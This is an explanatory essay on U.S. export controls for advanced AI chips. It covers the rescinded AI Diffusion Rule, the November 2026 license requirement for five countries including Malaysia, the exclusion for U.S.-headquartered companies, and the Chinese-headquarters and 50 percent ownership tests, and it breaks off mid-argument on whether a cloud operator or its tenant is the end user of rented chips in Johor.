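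The 80 percent figure is hard to accept as a forecast of lost sales. The United States is the largest market for AI chips, and the rule barely restricted sales there or to 18 wealthy allies. Buyers in Malaysia and the other middle-tier countries could still have bought American chips up to the limits. The argument about Chinese competitors was also weak at the time. Chinese developers were renting American chips in Johor on a large scale, which they would have had less reason to do if Chinese factories had been making enough good chips for the home market, let alone for export. The worry is more reasonable over a longer period, because a country that expects to reach its limit has a reason to look for a second supplier early.

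Supporters of the rule also answered the complaint about cloud computing. They argued that if Chinese companies could rent chips they could not import, leaving the cloud unregulated would create a large gap in the earlier controls. The Biden administration also wanted the biggest training clusters to remain in the United States and allied countries, where it expected security to be better. Oracle had more to lose than its rivals from a limit on any single country.

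Glueck made a stronger case against limiting American companies that nobody had accused of anything. The 7 percent share applied to all of a company's chips in Malaysia, whoever rented them, so a cluster serving Malaysian hospitals would have counted the same as one serving ByteDance. The limit would have forced Oracle to reduce its concentration in Johor, but would have allowed Oracle to do so by turning away the hospitals and keeping ByteDance as a customer.

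### Non-enforcement and the 2025 draft rule

The AI Diffusion Rule gave companies until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of its requirements. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. The agency said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Industry and foreign governments had protested the rule, according to Morrison Foerster.

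The announcement did not change the text of the regulations, which BIS amended only in November 2026. Until then, according to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear whether parts of the rule that had repeated older BIS guidance still applied. For the Johor arrangement, the practical result was that an American company could again ship any number of advanced chips to its own data center in Malaysia without a license, as it could in 2024.

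The administration soon considered a narrower replacement. On July 4, 2025, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule requiring licenses for AI chips bound for Malaysia and Thailand. The department wanted to stop intermediaries there from passing chips on to China, and it planned to combine the rule with the formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule. The draft rule would also have included exemptions to protect supply chains, because many chip companies send their products to Southeast Asia for packaging and testing.

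According to Bloomberg's sources, the draft would have let companies headquartered in the United States and a few dozen friendly countries continue shipping to Malaysia and Thailand without a license for a few months after publication. Summaries of the draft can make this temporary relief sound broader than it was. After it ended, an American cloud company might have needed licenses like anyone else. The draft was not final, and BIS did not issue it in that form.

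Malaysia responded within days, announcing on July 14 that anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips from the country would need a permit. The permit covers a different stage of a chip's journey from an American license, since it applies when chips leave Malaysia. If officials enforce it well, they could catch a dealer who imports servers into Johor and sends them on to Shenzhen, but the permit requirement doesn't apply to chips that stay in a Malaysian data center.

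Concern about smuggling continued in Congress. In an October 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the Republican senator Tom Cotton (2025) called Malaysia "a high-risk transshipment point" but credited its officials with starting to act. He proposed that the United States help Malaysia examine the ownership of new data center companies, and that chip makers add software or firmware to help prevent diversion. Chips with these features could clear customs faster. He did not ask for a license requirement. His measures would focus on individual companies and chips, while a destination rule treats every shipment to Malaysia as a risk until BIS has reviewed it.

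### The origin and dates of the November 2026 rule

The administration eventually returned to licensing by country, as part of a larger rule on remote access. According to the press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, wrote the rule and directed the work. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The unusual authorship does not make the rule less binding, but BIS must now interpret and enforce a text that other officials drafted, which could matter where the wording is unclear.

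The press release is dated November 15, 2026, and BIS filed the rule for public inspection on November 16. The rule took effect on November 19, when the Federal Register published it. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, because the sixtieth day after publication is a federal holiday.

An interim final rule takes effect before the agency considers public comments, though the agency may revise it afterward. BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual earlier round of comments. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. BIS nevertheless commonly uses it for chip controls, as it also did in 2022, 2023 and January 2025. The procedure gives buyers little time to stockpile chips before a restriction starts, but it leaves ambiguities that companies discover only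 after the rule takes effect.

The rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Gayed, the deleted provisions include the worldwide license requirement, the tiers and their limits, the exception for small orders, and validated end-user status for data centers. Morrison Foerster says a license exception remains for chips sent abroad for manufacturing. This exception matters to Malaysia, which has a large chip packaging industry as well as data centers.

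### The license requirement for five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the worldwide requirement with the older one for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil by name. BIS describes these five as countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips might end up with someone other than the declared recipient. Elsewhere in the same document it calls the risk "unacceptable", which is a stronger claim because a government may be prepared to accept an above-average risk.

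The requirement covers exports and reexports to the five countries and transfers within them. The server maker in Taiwan now needs a license to deliver its machine to a Malaysian buyer in Johor. If that buyer later sells the machine to another Malaysian company, that sale needs a license too. Small orders also appear to need one, because BIS deleted the exception that would have covered them. A Malaysian university that wants a single server with eight H100s would therefore need a license, just as a company that wants ten thousand would, unless another exception applies.

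This requirement largely does not apply to servers already in place on November 19. The five-country provision covers shipments and transfers, so an operator in Bangkok can keep using the chips it has. Shipments already on their way may qualify for a 30-day grace period. The 90-day period that some news coverage mentioned for pending sales applies instead to data centers that already supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, which need a license under a different part of the rule.

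The rule sets no national limit like the one in the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS could license more chips for Malaysia than the old limit allowed, or far fewer. A Malaysian developer can no longer calculate in advance how many chips it may buy, though under that earlier rule it could at least have compared its plans with a published figure.

The Secretary of Commerce can also add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. This partly addresses the problem that a tenant training AI models can easily move to another country with spare electricity. If Chinese companies begin renting large clusters in the Philippines, for example, the Secretary of Commerce can add the Philippines. But a designation comes after the demand has moved, and by then the first chips may already be there.

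BIS warned host governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. BIS may also add foreign companies that take part in evasion to the Entity List, the U.S. trade blacklist. So Malaysia's permit system could matter to Washington even though it does not change which shipments need an American license.

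### The exclusion for American companies

The five-country requirement does not apply to chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent there, as long as someone files the required reports. Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion more precisely, as covering U.S.-headquartered "ultimate consignees or end users". In the EAR, an ultimate consignee is the main party abroad that receives an item, not a shipping agent or other go-between. It is often, but not always, the end user.

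Unlike the relief in the 2025 draft, the exclusion has no announced end date. It also covers fewer companies, because businesses from friendly countries no longer qualify. It is more generous to American cloud companies than the AI Diffusion Rule was. Under that rule, the company with one million H100s in the earlier example could have placed 70,000 of them in Malaysia. As far as location is concerned, it may now place any number there without prior approval.

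Accounts differ on who must report. Stan writes that the American companies are exempt as long as they file monthly reports, while the law firm Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must report. The law firm is more likely to be right, because the exclusion is, according to Gayed, in part 743 of the EAR, which generally requires reports from whoever makes the shipment.

The two accounts agree when an American cloud company ships its own servers from Texas to Johor, because the company is then the exporter. They differ when it buys from a server maker in Taiwan that delivers straight to Malaysia. According to the law firm, the server maker is the reexporter and must file the report. The cloud company's exemption would then depend on another company's report, so the cloud company has good reason to require that report in the purchase contract. Gayed gives December 1,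 2026 as the first monthly deadline, 12 days after the rule took effect.

### Four buyers in Johor

The exclusion is easy to apply to some buyers and hard to apply to others. In each case below, a server maker in Taiwan plans to send a thousand H100s to a data center in Johor.

The buyer, Oracle's Malaysian subsidiary, is a Malaysian company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. If the subsidiary receives the servers and runs them, it qualifies both as ultimate consignee and as end user. The server maker then needs no license under the five-country requirement, as long as the reports are filed. Oracle rents the hall from DayOne, a Singaporean company, but this does not change the result, because a landlord that supplies only space and power does not receive the servers.

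The shipment to **a Japanese operator** needs a license, even though Japan is a close ally and the same operator could receive the same chips in Tokyo without one. The result would have been different under the AI Diffusion Rule, which let Japanese companies apply for universal validated end-user status on much the same terms as American ones. The operator could avoid the requirement by renting servers that an American company owns and runs in Johor, but it would then be a competitor's customer.

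If a Malaysian operator leases all its capacity to Oracle, whether the exclusion applies depends on what the operator is leasing. If it provides an empty hall and Oracle brings in its own machines, Oracle receives the chips and the case is the same as the first one. If the Malaysian company buys the servers, it is the ultimate consignee, and the exclusion can apply only if Oracle counts as the end user.

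Oracle has a plausible claim to the exclusion if it takes over whole machines and runs them with its own staff. The claim is weaker if the Malaysian company operates the servers and Oracle only logs in, because Oracle then looks like any other tenant. Treating Oracle as the end user of a chip it rents in Johor would also be awkward for Oracle, because a Chinese company that rents one of Oracle's own chips could then be an end user too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summarizes the exclusion as applying to chips "destined to" American companies, which suggests that it depends on who receives the chips. The server maker would be wise to apply for a license or ask BIS for advice before it ships.

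**A joint venture half owned by an American company.** Suppose an American cloud company and a Malaysian property group each own 50 percent of a new company headquartered in Johor, Malaysia. Because of where it is headquartered, the venture needs an American ultimate parent to qualify for the exemption. If "ultimate parent" means the company that controls the whole chain of ownership, the venture may not have one, because neither shareholder holds a majority.

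Half ownership by an American company may not be enough to qualify for the exemption. In September 2025, BIS adopted a rule that extended blacklisting to companies owned 50 percent or more by listed companies, though it suspended the rule that November. One could cite that rule to argue that half is enough, but it widened a restriction, and BIS need not apply the same test when a company asks for an exemption. The partners could reduce the doubt by giving the American company a majority and control of the board. If they keep equal shares, the server maker should assume that it needs a license.

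The last two cases matter because such arrangements are common in the region. Oracle leases its sites, and its planned service in Thailand depends on a local telecommunications company. A small change in the contract, such as having a different partner buy the servers, could determine whether a shipment needs a license, even though the same people would use the same chips in the same building.

### Accountability and favoritism

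The main argument for the exemption is that the United States can hold an American company to account. Its executives are subject to American law, American courts can demand its records, and a willful violation of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison. A dealer in a third country may be a shell company that closes once investigators arrive. Stan mentions Megaspeed, a Singapore company that U.S. officials suspect of passing on NVIDIA chips. If diversion is the danger, it makes sense to examine unfamiliar buyers first and let companies such as Microsoft ship chips to their own facilities.

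Besides legal penalties, BIS can punish foreign operators by cutting off their supply of chips, a threat that any company dependent on NVIDIA has to take seriously. The government also has informal influence over American companies, as in the reported cancellation of Oracle's contract with Tencent. A Malaysian or Japanese operator might also have yielded, but Oracle has other business with the American government and so more reason to stay on good terms with it.

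Where a company is headquartered is still a rough test of whether it can be trusted. BIS had to examine each company before granting it validated end-user status. The new exclusion covers American companies as a group, so a small GPU cloud founded last year in Texas qualifies just as Microsoft does, while an established Japanese telecommunications company does not. BIS can use the monthly reports to see where chips went, but only after they have been shipped. An American startup with few assets and one large foreign customer may not be much easier to hold to account than a reputable company in Tokyo.

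The exemption also gives American companies a commercial advantage. A Thai technology industry source in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to face the least disruption, while Thai and other non-American operators wait longer and pay more for the same chips. Some corporate customers may choose an American cloud because its supply is more certain. This is a forecast from one anonymous person in an industry that stands to lose. But Gayed, who writes for American investors and welcomes the rule, describes the same advantage as a benefit.

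Some advantage for American companies is consistent with the government's aim of spreading American technology, but it is harder to reconcile with the reason BIS gives for the five-country requirement. A Thai operator with a good record has to apply for a license because of a risk that other companies in the country created. If it gives up and its customers move to Amazon, the United States gains market share, but the risk of diversion falls only if the Thai operator was likely to divert chips.

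The most serious gap is that the exclusion depends on who receives the chips, regardless of who rents them. Oracle can bring a hundred thousand chips into Johor without a license under the five-country requirement, even if it intends to rent them all to ByteDance. The Malaysian university, by contrast, needs a license for eight chips that will never leave its campus or serve a foreign customer. BIS took the position in 2009 that providing cloud computing is not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The later rental therefore did not need a license either.

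The exclusion still has a use, because smuggling and renting are separate problems. An American operator that keeps its servers in the data center has prevented diversion in the ordinary sense, whoever the tenant is. But remote access was the reason for the November rule, and the exclusion favors some of the operators that Chinese companies were most likely to rent from. The drafters dealt with these rentals through a separate control on computing supplied to Chinese customers, which applies in every country and covers American operators too. Without that control, the five-country requirement would have left Oracle's business with ByteDance untouched while adding a license requirement to almost everyone else's purchases.

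## Rules keyed to a Chinese headquarters or parent company

U.S. chip controls also cover the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Since November 17, 2023, an exporter has needed a license to supply advanced computing items to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China, wherever the buyer itself is located. In 2024, a server for a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a license, while the same server for a Malaysian bank did not.

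### The 2023 control

BIS wrote the requirement as an end-user control in section 744.23 of the EAR. It complements the destination rule of the same date, which covers 45 destinations according to Latham & Watkins' *US Department of Commerce Continues to Expand Export Controls Related to Semiconductors* (2023). The headquarters control applies everywhere else outside the United States. In the law firm's example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany generally cannot receive advanced chips without a license, even though Germany is a close American partner.

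The 2025 text of the section, BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, still requires a license if an exporter has "knowledge" that an item is for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. Because of the word "for", the control can apply even when the item is delivered to someone else. For example, a server maker in Taiwan needs a license to ship eight H100s to a Malaysian dealer if it knows that the dealer has already agreed to sell them to a Chinese group's subsidiary.

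The text gives one example of a covered company, a cloud or data server provider headquartered in China that operates elsewhere. So BIS was already concerned in 2023 about data centers outside China, at least those with Chinese owners.

BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications for such a buyer if the chips were in the top data center category, 3A090.a, which includes the H100. It reviewed applications for less powerful chips case by case, and some of those chips qualified for a license exception it had created in 2023. BIS (2024) later amended the regulations to make clear that Chinese-owned companies, "wherever located", could use only a short list of exceptions for these items.

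### Headquarters, parents, ownership and control

The control depends on two terms, "headquartered in" and "ultimate parent company". BIS defined neither in 2023. It asked for public comments on what they should mean and on whether exporters could get the information needed to apply them, as Latham & Watkins noted. In the 2025 text, both terms still appear without the quotation marks that BIS puts around defined terms such as "knowledge" and "production".

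| Term | Ordinary meaning | Use in the 2025 text of the headquarters control |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | The place from which top managers run a company | Decides whether the control applies, but has no definition |
| Subsidiary | A company that another company owns wholly or mostly, or otherwise controls | Does not appear |
| Ultimate parent | The company at the top of a chain of ownership | Decides whether the control applies, but has no definition |
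| Ownership | A share of a company's equity | Appears only in the policy for reviewing licenses, as "majority-owned" |
| Control | The power to direct a company's decisions, through votes, board seats or contracts | Does not appear as a test of who is a parent |

The ordinary meanings of "headquarters" and "parent" are enough for most companies, but they become a problem when a company has its registered office in one country and its executives in another, or when ownership and control are in different hands. Suppose a Chinese company holds 15 percent of a Singapore company's shares, with ten votes per share, and every other share carries one vote. The Chinese company then has about 64 percent of the votes (150 of 235 for every 100 shares). It is the parent if "parent" means the company in control, as in international accounting standards, but not if it means the majority owner.

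The license review policy in the same section set a presumption of approval for end users headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries, provided that no entity headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country held a majority stake in them. BIS could have used the same majority test to decide who needs a license, but it used "ultimate parent" instead, which suggests that the two are not identical. This is weak evidence, because drafters often use different words for the same idea. A careful exporter would treat either majority ownership or control by a Chinese company as enough to require a license.

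The November 2026 rule requires data centers, foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or D:5 countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security makes this check part of a company's due diligence, so finding a small Chinese shareholder doesn't by itself mean a shipment needs a license.

### How the control came into doubt

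In January 2025, BIS moved the most powerful chips and servers, those in the ".a" categories, from section 744.23 to the AI Diffusion Rule's new worldwide license requirement in section 742.6. It did so because that requirement would have covered a Chinese-owned buyer in Malaysia anyway. The less powerful ".b" items remained under a separate headquarters control.

The move became a problem in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements, including the worldwide license requirement that now covered the H100. Read literally, the regulations and the announcement together meant that a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license for a weaker chip but not for an H100. A cautious exporter might have guessed that BIS did not intend this, but the regulations did not make that clear.

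The old section, 744.23, required a license only if the exporter had knowledge of the buyer's Chinese headquarters or parent. The new section is in part 742, where requirements usually depend on the item and its destination, regardless of what the exporter knows. A seller deceived by a customer about the customer's parent would probably have had a better defense under the old section.

Some chips may have reached Chinese groups during this period. *The U.S. is closing a loophole that let Chinese firms buy Nvidia* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which a source in the chip supply chain said hundreds of thousands were sold through the gap in about a year. If 200,000 of them were B200s, their combined TPP would be about 7.2 billion, nearly four-fifths of Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate for the whole DayOne campus at Nusajaya. But the sales figure comes from one anonymous source, and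 the mix of chips is unknown.

NVIDIA told Reuters that the Commerce Department had already informed it of the license requirement by letter. The letter makes large direct sales by NVIDIA less likely, but it doesn't rule out sales by server makers and dealers, who may not have received one.

On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a "rule" and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress and to the head of the office. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the office cannot make BIS enforce a license requirement, so the finding probably had little practical effect.

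### The May 2026 guidance

On May 31, 2026, BIS answered exporters' questions in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, stating that the headquarters control had applied all along. BIS reasoned that the control began in 2023, more than a year before the AI Diffusion Rule, which only moved it to another section, and that the control was therefore unaffected when BIS stopped enforcing what was new in that rule in 2025.

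This is a reasonable reading of the 2025 announcement, in which BIS referred to "new" compliance requirements. But it meant that BIS was enforcing the same paragraph of section 742.6 only for Chinese-owned buyers. Exporters could not have learned this from the regulations alone, so they could argue that BIS had not given them fair notice.

Because BIS was stating its view of existing law, unlicensed shipments from the previous year could be violations. BIS also referred to the procedure for voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own possible violations. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* treats this as a possible sign that BIS would pay more attention to past sales.

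A smaller question was whether the guidance covered only the chips and servers in 3A090.a and 4A090.a. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), which the agency updated on June 17, confirmed that related ".z" items containing the same chips also need a license. Otherwise, whether a server needed a license could have depended on its control category.

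Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argued that the guidance did not fix a problem further up the supply chain. The problem, Tolomia reports, was that foundries such as TSMC no longer had to apply heightened scrutiny to check that they weren't making advanced chips for Chinese shell companies. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways foundries and packaging companies can show that an unapproved designer's chip falls outside the top control category. Morrison Foerster explains that the affected options depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS thus applies much the same test to chip designers as to chip buyers.

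The November 2026 rule also removed the worldwide requirement that BIS had moved the headquarters control into. BIS still treats the control as current. It writes that "at present" shipments to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent need a license, and it calls its new restriction on remote access a "logical extension" of that requirement.

### Relief for "bona fide operators"

The guidance could have caused trouble for data centers that already had the chips. The EAR generally forbid anyone to use, store or service an item they know was exported illegally. If a data center in Johor learned from the guidance that its supplier had needed a license, it might have had to switch off its servers.

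BIS avoided this by granting temporary relief. It said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators of data centers" to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of the items if their activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define "bona fide operators" or give a date for further guidance. Greenberg Traurig reads the relief as covering operators that were already using such items.

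"Bona fide" could describe the business or the purchase. If it describes the business, an operator might qualify by running a real data center with real customers and not acting as a front for someone else. If it describes the purchase, the operator might have to show that it bought the chips honestly, believing that nobody needed a license. A Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary with a busy data center could easily qualify as a real business. Whether it bought the chips honestly would depend on what its managers knew in 2025, which a supplier or repair company can hardly check.

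On either reading, the relief does not cover new purchases or protect the exporter that made the original shipment. The subsidiary could keep its servers running, but its supplier needed a license to deliver more.

### The 50 percent rule for blacklisted companies

BIS wrote a more exact ownership test for the Entity List, which names companies and other parties that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Until 2025, the list's license requirements did not automatically apply to a listed company's subsidiaries. The Affiliates Rule, published on September 30, 2025, extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. The same test applied to owners on the Military End-User List and on parts of the Treasury Department's sanctions list.

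The test considers only ownership, not control, according to the data company Kharon. It adds together the stakes of different listed owners, so two with 25 percent each are enough. The rule extends from listed owners to the companies below them, so a company is not covered merely because it owns a listed subsidiary.

In a chain of companies, ownership is calculated separately at each level. In an example from Kharon, listed Company A owns 35 percent of Company C, and listed Company B owns another 15 percent. Together they own 50 percent, so the restrictions apply to C. If C owns 50 percent of Company D, they apply to D as well. The law firm Baker McKenzie warns companies against multiplying the percentages, which would give the listed owners an indirect stake in D of only 25 percent (0.50 × 0.50). If C sold one percentage point of its stake in D, the rule would no longer cover D, though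 the indirect stake would fall only from 25 to 24.5 percent.

Even for companies below the 50 percent threshold, BIS described significant minority ownership by a listed company, or shared board members, as a red flag that an exporter must resolve before shipping. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Warns Industry About Added Compliance Obligations for New 50% Rule* (2025) reports that BIS also warned exporters they could be liable without having known of a violation. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a buyer but cannot establish how much, it needs a license.

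| | Headquarters control | 50 percent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which owners matter | An ultimate parent headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, on a blacklist or not | Parties on the specified blacklists, whatever their country |
| Threshold | None stated | 50 percent or more |
| Several minority owners | The text has no rule for adding stakes | Stakes of listed owners count together |
| Control without ownership | May be enough | Not enough |
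| Which items need a license | Advanced computing items | The same items as for the listed owner |
| Status on December 5, 2026 | In force | Suspended |

The suspension came out of trade talks with China. It began on November 10, 2025, and was to last one year, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to January 10, 2027. According to Kharon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signaled the extension in September, citing work on a wider agreement. The rule's return in January is therefore uncertain.

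The suspension of the 50 percent rule makes less difference to AI chips than to other goods. If a blacklisted company in Shenzhen wholly owns a Malaysian firm, the headquarters control already covers advanced chips for that firm. The 50 percent rule would add firms owned jointly by several blacklisted companies, none of which is the parent, and subsidiaries of blacklisted companies based outside China and the other D:5 countries.

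### A ByteDance subsidiary and a company that moved to Singapore

If ByteDance's wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore orders a thousand H100s for a data center in Johor, the server maker needs a license because ByteDance is headquartered in Beijing. This is true even if the subsidiary has its own executives and customers in Singapore. Many Chinese internet groups also have a Cayman Islands holding company as their ultimate parent. A license would still be needed if the group's managers run that company from Beijing, because the control depends on where a company is headquartered, not where it is incorporated.

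Since November 19, 2026, the same order has needed a license for a second reason, because Malaysia is one of the five countries BIS named. If BIS removed Malaysia from that list, a Malaysian bank could again buy chips without a license, but the ByteDance subsidiary would still need one.

A company that Chinese founders started in Hangzhou and later moved to Singapore is harder to classify. The founders' nationality is not part of the test. If the chief executive and senior managers now run the company from Singapore and it has no Chinese parent at any level, the headquarters control does not apply to its purchases. If only the registered office moved and the managers still work in Hangzhou, the company is probably still headquartered in China. BIS has not specified how many executives must move, or whether where the board meets counts for more than where most of the staff work.

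Even if the company genuinely moves its headquarters to Singapore, any research subsidiary it keeps in Hangzhou is still headquartered in China and remains subject to the headquarters control. The control does not cover chips that the Singapore parent buys for its own use, but it does cover chips that the parent buys to pass on to the subsidiary. If engineers across the group share one cluster, the exporter may be unable to tell the two kinds of purchase apart.

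Personal ownership creates a similar gap, because the control refers to a parent company. If a Chinese citizen personally owns a company that operates from Singapore, there may be no parent company. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises exporters to trace their customers' ultimate beneficial owners, who are usually the people at the end of the ownership chain. This is still useful, because it may lead to a Chinese company that the customer did not mention.

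### Spin-offs and investment funds

DayOne, the Johor landlord, separated from the Shanghai company GDS in January 2025. Before then, an exporter would have had good reason to treat GDS as DayOne's ultimate parent and apply for a license. Whether GDS is still the parent depends on how much ownership and control it kept. If it kept a 35 percent stake but could not appoint most of the board, it would probably not be the parent. However, if the test is control, a 35 percent stake with a majority of the votes would make it the parent.

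Other ties can remain after a separation, such as shared directors, loans, or an option to buy the business back. None of these automatically makes the former owner a parent, but an exporter should still ask about them, as it would under the 50 percent rule's warnings about minority owners.

DayOne's shareholders would affect the license if DayOne bought servers itself, but not when a tenant such as Oracle installs its own servers in a DayOne hall. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips at Nusajaya as unknown, so outsiders cannot tell whether the headquarters control applied to those chips.

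Investment funds are designed to separate ownership from control. Suppose a fund manager in Singapore raises 10 percent of a fund's money from each of six Chinese companies and the remaining 40 percent from other investors. The fund then buys a Malaysian GPU cloud. The Chinese companies supplied 60 percent of the money, but none of them runs the fund or holds a majority, so the GPU cloud probably has no Chinese ultimate parent.

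The 50 percent rule, if it were in force, would change the result only if enough of the investors were blacklisted. If five of the six were, and their interests in the fund counted as ownership, their combined stake would reach 50 percent, and the restrictions would extend to the fund and the GPU cloud. A single Chinese investor with 20 percent could deserve more attention than all six if its contract let it replace the manager or approve every large purchase.

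### TikTok's U.S. joint venture

TikTok's American business is now partly separate from ByteDance. In December 2025, ByteDance and TikTok signed agreements with Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake, and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, according to Fortune's *TikTok agrees U.S. joint venture deal with Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX* (2025). They closed the deal by January 22, 2026, as Caixin Global's *TikTok Completes US Spinoff to Keep App Online* (2026) reports, and established TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC.

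TechInformed gives the planned ownership from an internal memo by TikTok's chief executive:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 15% |
| Silver Lake | 15% |
| MGX | 15% |
| Other new investors | 5% |
| Affiliates of some existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |

Oracle is a minority owner of the venture and has not bought TikTok. Chain Store Age confirms its 15 percent stake and describes it as one of three managing investors, which gives it some influence. Oracle also appears to be a supplier, but that does not make it the venture's parent. According to an AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's page, a U.S. cloud, apparently Oracle's, will secure the recommendation algorithm for American users.

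ByteDance's 19.9 percent stake does not make it the parent either, unless it has contractual powers that the ownership figures don't show. There is no reason under either test to combine its stake with those of its investors' affiliates, though together they total exactly 50 percent. An investor in ByteDance is not a ByteDance subsidiary and need not be Chinese, and the 50 percent rule adds together only the stakes of blacklisted owners.

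If the venture is headquartered in the United States, as seems likely, it falls outside the headquarters control. It could then use the exclusion for American companies to install chips in Johor, if the exporter filed the required reports. Regardless of its headquarters, it could buy chips for an American data center without an export license, because a delivery inside the country is not an export. ByteDance itself is still headquartered in Beijing, so shipments to its subsidiaries outside the United States still need a license.

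### Buyers and tenants

The headquarters control makes it hard for ByteDance to own advanced chips in Johor, but as written it does not stop ByteDance from renting them. The control does not apply when the buyer is Oracle or a Malaysian operator with no Chinese parent. Since November 19, however, the Malaysian operator's supplier has needed a license because of where the chips are going.

The chip rules of October 2023 did not directly restrict the sale of computing power to Chinese companies, as Latham & Watkins explained at the time. BIS acknowledged when it wrote the rules that rented computing could weaken its controls, and asked cloud companies whether they could comply with further rules. In the text, BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider, which buys chips and sells computing, but no corresponding example of a Chinese company that rents computing from someone else.

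BIS's 2009 position that cloud computing was not subject to the EAR supported the same conclusion. The agency reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The 2023 control could cover the Johor rental only if chips that Oracle buys, owns and operates can still be "for" ByteDance.

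## Who the end user of a rented chip is

When Oracle installs a server in Johor and ByteDance rents it, both companies could be considered its user. Oracle receives and maintains the machine, while ByteDance decides what it computes and keeps the results. Which company counts as the end user can affect whether an export needs a license. Entity List restrictions, for example, apply when a blacklisted company is the purchaser, a consignee or the end user in a transaction. If a tenant can be an end user, an exporter that knows a blacklisted company will rent the chips may need a license to ship them to the operator.

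### Purchaser, consignee and end user

BIS defines the roles in section 748.5 of the EAR, which helps applicants fill in a license application.

| Role | Definition in brief |
|---|---|
| Purchaser | The person abroad who agrees to buy the item for delivery to the ultimate consignee |
| Intermediate consignee | An agent, such as a bank or freight forwarder, that takes possession of the item in order to deliver it |
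| Ultimate consignee | The main party abroad that receives the item |
| End user | The person abroad that "receives and ultimately uses" the item |

The same party can be the purchaser, ultimate consignee and end user, as when a Malaysian university buys a server for its own laboratory. Different parties can also hold these roles. If a finance company in Singapore buys the Johor servers and leases them to the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company, the finance company is the purchaser and the subsidiary is the ultimate consignee. The forwarder that brings the servers from the airport is an intermediate consignee.

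None of the definitions mentions a customer who uses an item without receiving it. BIS wrote the definitions in 2000 and amended them in August 2008, a few months before it issued its first opinion on cloud computing.

### The argument for the operator

The argument that the operator is the end user has three premises:

1. An end user must both receive an item and ultimately use it.
2. The operator receives the chip, and the tenant does not.
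3. Running a chip in order to sell computing is a way of using it.

The definition of an end user joins "receives" and "ultimately uses" with "and", so an end user must receive the item as well as ultimately use it. Anyone who argues that receipt isn't required has to explain why BIS included it.

In most cloud rentals, only the operator receives the chip. The operator signs for the server, owns it and can switch it off, while the tenant logs in remotely. This becomes doubtful when a tenant takes over a locked hall for years and its own staff maintain the machines. Regardless of the contract's wording, the tenant then has something close to possession.

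It is harder to say whether selling computing counts as use. The EAR's glossary defines "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. A data center operator does almost all of these, while a tenant does at most the first. But BIS wrote that list mainly for controls on technical know-how, so it is only a guide to what "uses" means in section 748.5.

The definition of an end user excludes intermediaries, but an ordinary cloud company is not an intermediary because it keeps the chips instead of passing them on. Similarly, an airline that buys a plane is its user even though the passengers decide where they want to go. If the airline leases the plane to another carrier that flies it with its own crew, the second carrier becomes the user. Most cloud tenants resemble passengers, but a tenant that runs a whole cluster with its own staff resembles the second carrier.

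### The argument for the tenant

The rival argument starts from what the chip is for:

1. The person who ultimately uses a chip is the one who decides what it computes and gets the result.
2. The tenant does both.
3. A tenant receives the chip, in the sense that matters, by receiving access to it.

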